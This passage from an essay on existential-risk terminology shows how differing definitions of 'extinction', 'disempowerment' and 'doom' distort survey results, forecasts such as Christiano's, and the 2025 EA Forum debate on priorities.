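The word "or" causes a bigger problem, because someone who answered 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace and colleagues didn't ask anyone about extinction alone, so nobody can separate the two. What "similarly" severe disempowerment includes is also unclear. Respondents who disagreed about whether a permanent human dictatorship qualifies would give different probabilities even if they agreed about how likely the dictatorship was.

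Grace and colleagues asked separately how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. But such control need not be permanent. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

Every participant also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the latter. The median probability for extremely bad effects was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave at least 10%. Because these numbers are close to the answers about extinction and disempowerment, Grace and colleagues suggest that people had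 mostly imagined those outcomes. They may be right, but similar averages don't show that people were thinking of the same events. "Extremely bad" should include extinction, severe disempowerment and anything comparably bad, so one would expect answers to this question to be higher than those about extinction and disempowerment.

People also tend to drop the second half of the wording when they describe the results. The paper presents the three questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the survey's framing, keeps "disempowerment" but puts it in brackets after "extinction". Readers may then remember only that AI researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction, although the researchers were not asked about extinction alone.

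Newer surveys haven't cleared this up. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group behind the survey ran another round in 2024, with results "coming soon". In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025 with similar findings. The two other examples he already knew were a few years old.

The newest large survey seems to point the other way, but it asked AI researchers what worried them, which is different from asking how likely something is. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers were very different from the headlines about doom. In the 2023 survey, too, false information came first among the eleven scenarios, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues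 ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe came only seventh. Yet most participants gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same opinions could therefore support one headline saying that researchers fear the end of humanity and another saying that they have other worries.

### Forecasts of deaths

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the narrower question of whether AI would cause humanity to go extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general.

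Subtracting the AI experts' 3% from the 5% or 10% in the larger survey doesn't give the chance of disempowerment, because the two groups contained different people, the questions had different time limits, and the tournament's estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval for AI experts runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

MacAskill cites the tournament and the Ragnarök series on the forecasting site Metaculus as evidence about the chance of survival. The Ragnarök questions are about whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity, and whether a catastrophe of a given kind would kill 95% or more. Neither source measures Surviving in MacAskill and Trammell's sense, because survivors of such a disaster might rebuild civilisation, and a permanent dictatorship might begin without killing many people.

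People often make the mistake of combining a probability based on one definition with a value based on another. Using these forecasts in MacAskill and Trammell's model would be an example. In their illustration, the chance of not surviving is 20% and Flourishing is 0.1, which makes non-flourishing 36 times as large a problem as not surviving. Replacing the 20% with the tournament's figures for extinction caused by AI would raise the ratio to about 180 with the 4.75% estimate and about 2,360 with the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the 0.1 is an average over futures that have avoided both extinction and near-worthless AI takeovers. If only extinction counted as failure, most of those takeovers would count as survival and lower the average. The tournament's figures also leave out extinction from any other cause.

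### One person's three answers

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano dealt with this problem in 2023 by publishing separate probabilities for outcomes people tend to call "doom". The EA Forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
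| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. He presented the numbers as rough guesses and said he might give quite different ones on another day. But the gap between 20% and 46% exists because they are probabilities of different outcomes. Anyone who asked him for his probability of doom could have got either figure, depending on what they meant by "doom".

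Christiano gave a 46% chance that we will have ruined our future within ten years of powerful AI arriving. This consists of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for ruining the future in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The chance that most humans die is 20%, which combines that 9% with an 11% chance that they die because of a takeover. By these estimates, most people are still alive after ten years in the other 26%, which is more than half of the ruined futures.

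Christiano makes a small slip in this otherwise careful list. He first describes the 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, but then adds it to the total as a probability of extinction, even though a war that killed 60% of humanity would not be extinction. He later acknowledged that he had been imprecise.

Suppose, with invented values, that the future is worth 0.5 if nothing goes wrong, 0 if most humans die, and 0.3 if we ruin it but most people survive. Christiano's estimates imply a 20% chance of the second outcome and a 26% chance of the third, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.152. Applying the full loss of 0.5 to his combined 46% would give 0.23, about half as much again. Using only the 20% would give 0.10 and miss about a third of the loss.

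### A debate in which the sides changed places

In March 2025 the EA Forum held a week-long debate about priorities, called Existential Choices. Users were asked whether "reducing the chance of our extinction" is a better use of extra effort "on the margin" than "increasing the value of futures where we survive" (Tremlett, 2025, *Discussion Thread*). They placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

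In the footnotes, "on the margin" meant that voters should consider where one more talented person or funder would do the most good, and "our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life. Work to increase value had to do so by means other than reducing the risk of extinction. Under the rules, preventing irreversibly bad futures that don't lead to extinction, such as permanent rule by an immortal dictator, counted as increasing value.

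Under this definition, an AI that kills every human and carries on has not caused extinction, so preventing the takeover counts as improving futures in which "we" survive. In Tremlett's symposium for the debate, MacAskill warned that this would confuse people because most AI safety work would fall on the opposite side from the one they expected. He thought that few people who understood the statement properly would agree with it.

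Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement. He thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention, but that work on it is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. Another user thought Cotton-Barratt had read the scale backwards. William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. Two people could therefore both give AI takeover top priority and still vote on opposite sides.

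Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing, but said in Tremlett's thread that he would lean towards agreeing if "existential" replaced "extinction" and "thrive" replaced "survive". His answer could change with the wording even if his priorities stayed the same. Any total of the votes combines answers to at least two different questions, so it is poor evidence of what the forum's users wanted to prioritise.

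The participants' estimates of extinction this century also varied widely. Fin Moorhouse thought the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life was much less than 1% likely, partly because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for passing a point of no return, where humans and most other mammals die out and no technologically capable species ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave about 90% unless there is a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligent AI.

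This gap is partly a disagreement about facts. Colbourn expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere and doubts that it would be conscious, while MacAskill thinks it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. But the gap also comes from different definitions. Colbourn doubted that AI successors would count as "life" or matter morally, whereas Moorhouse counted any surviving AI as survival. If Colbourn had used Moorhouse's definition, his 90% could have fallen to almost nothing without any change in what he expected to happen.

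Andreas Mogensen suggested that a bioengineered pandemic that kills all humans might be the most important scenario for the debate, because he thinks a technological culture like ours is unlikely to evolve again. Someone who expected another species to replace us would count many of the same pandemics as survivable.

Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a world of machines that aren't conscious or morally valuable would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagree about morality would then also disagree about what extinction is. He asked what would happen if one small part of such an AI system had a little moral value. The definition would then need a threshold, although extinction had seemed to be the only outcome that didn't need one.

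MacAskill had proposed a finer division, into four kinds of work:

- making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all
- making futures under human control better
- making futures under AI control better
- making futures under human control more likely

Cotton-Barratt suggested putting AI takeover on the same side of the debate as extinction, which is probably where most people expect to find it. Permanent human dictatorship would still be on the flourishing side, along with futures in which humans are free but make serious moral mistakes. I think the four categories are more useful than either way of combining them, since a person can say which kind of work is most urgent without first deciding whether to call it survival or flourishing.

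### How the confusion reaches priorities

An argument can also weaken when its terms change meaning partway through. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, described the debate as a choice between reducing existential risk and improving the quality of futures in which humanity survives. He argued that improving those futures is significantly less tractable, because long-term developments are complex and reliable interventions are hard to identify. But the debate statement was about extinction, and the rules counted work on other existential risks as improving the future. Under those rules, if preventing AI takeover is tractable, that is a reason to reject the statement. Convergence Analysis had already warned against this sort of concept creep in discussions of existential risk.

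People can also attribute public support to the wrong category. In the symposium, the user OscarD suggested that more people would be willing to work on preventing extinction than on changing the long-term future in other ways. MacAskill agreed, reasoning that because the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, Americans should together be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he took the figure as a sign of how much demand there could be for preventing such catastrophes, and therefore of how neglected flourishing is by comparison.

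Tremlett and another participant doubted the calculation, because officials use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller projects. Even if the calculation is right, it measures how much living people want to avoid dying, and that includes dying in an AI takeover that kills everyone. In the debate, preventing such a takeover counted as work on the value of the future, so the calculation can't show that everything on that side is neglected. It better supports MacAskill's own examples of neglected work, such as making good use of resources outside the solar system, or making the future under a misaligned AI somewhat better even if the AI kills us all.

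The opposite mistake is to use agreement about extinction to support a much broader agenda. In the debate, Tremlett favoured reducing extinction risk partly because most moral views recommend it. As with the political defence of Maxipok, that agreement doesn't extend to everything a broad definition covers. For example, a charity might cite a poll in which nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction, then spend its donations on making sure humanity eventually settles other galaxies. Some respondents might strongly object. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar problem for the whole field in their objection to the techno-utopian approach.

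Comparisons of spending depend just as much on classification. Maxime Riché asked in the symposium how effective altruists divide their grants between extinction risks and what he called alignment risks, meaning threats to the value of futures in which intelligent life survives. A hypothetical funder with $100 million might spend $60 million on AI alignment, $20 million on preventing pandemics, and $20 million on preventing dictatorship and protecting digital minds. If alignment counts as survival work, survival gets $80 million and flourishing gets $20 million. If it counts as flourishing work, the totals are reversed. A donor who wanted to fund the more neglected category would therefore choose flourishing under the first classification and survival under the second.

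Dividing the alignment money equally between survival and flourishing wouldn't solve this, because the same project may help with both. Tejas Subramaniam placed himself near the centre of the scale partly for this reason, since he thinks much of the existential risk from AI comes from futures in which humanity loses power but some people survive. Work against dictatorship may likewise prevent both a permanent tyranny and the war that would have been needed to establish or overthrow it.

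A more informative question is which projects would gain or lose money if people changed their minds about the contrast between survival and flourishing. When another participant asked this, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. More caution about building superintelligent AI, for instance, would make both extinction and bad surviving futures less likely. He did find that methods for controlling AI systems and work on asteroids and supervolcanoes look more promising if extinction is the main concern, and that work on the sentience and rights of digital minds looks better if the main concern is how good the future will be.

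### What a clear comparison must state

Most of these problems would be easier to notice if people who gave a probability of disaster, and used it to set priorities, stated five things:

- The event they have in mind. They should say whether it requires human deaths, the end of all intelligent life from Earth, or a loss of human control, and give separate probabilities where they can, as Christiano did.
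- The threshold. Words like "severe" leave others to guess whether a future with a tenth of its possible value counts.
- The baseline for the loss, which could be the best feasible future, the value they currently expect, or something else.
- The time horizon. A takeover in 2110 is outside a forecast that ends in 2100, but might be within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. It also helps to say how long the loss would have to last.
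- The value of the future if the event doesn't happen, without which nobody can tell how much good it does to prevent it.

One person might estimate a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes permanent control by 2100, whether or not humans survive. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, they might value a takeover at less than 0.01 and a future without one at 0.4 on average. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then add about 0.004 to expected value. Another person might accept all these estimates except the 0.4, which they would lower to 0.1, perhaps because they expect humans to waste most of what they control. For them, the same reduction in risk would add only about 0.001, and the 0.3 difference between the two averages would be a reason to work on what humans do with the future if they keep control of it.
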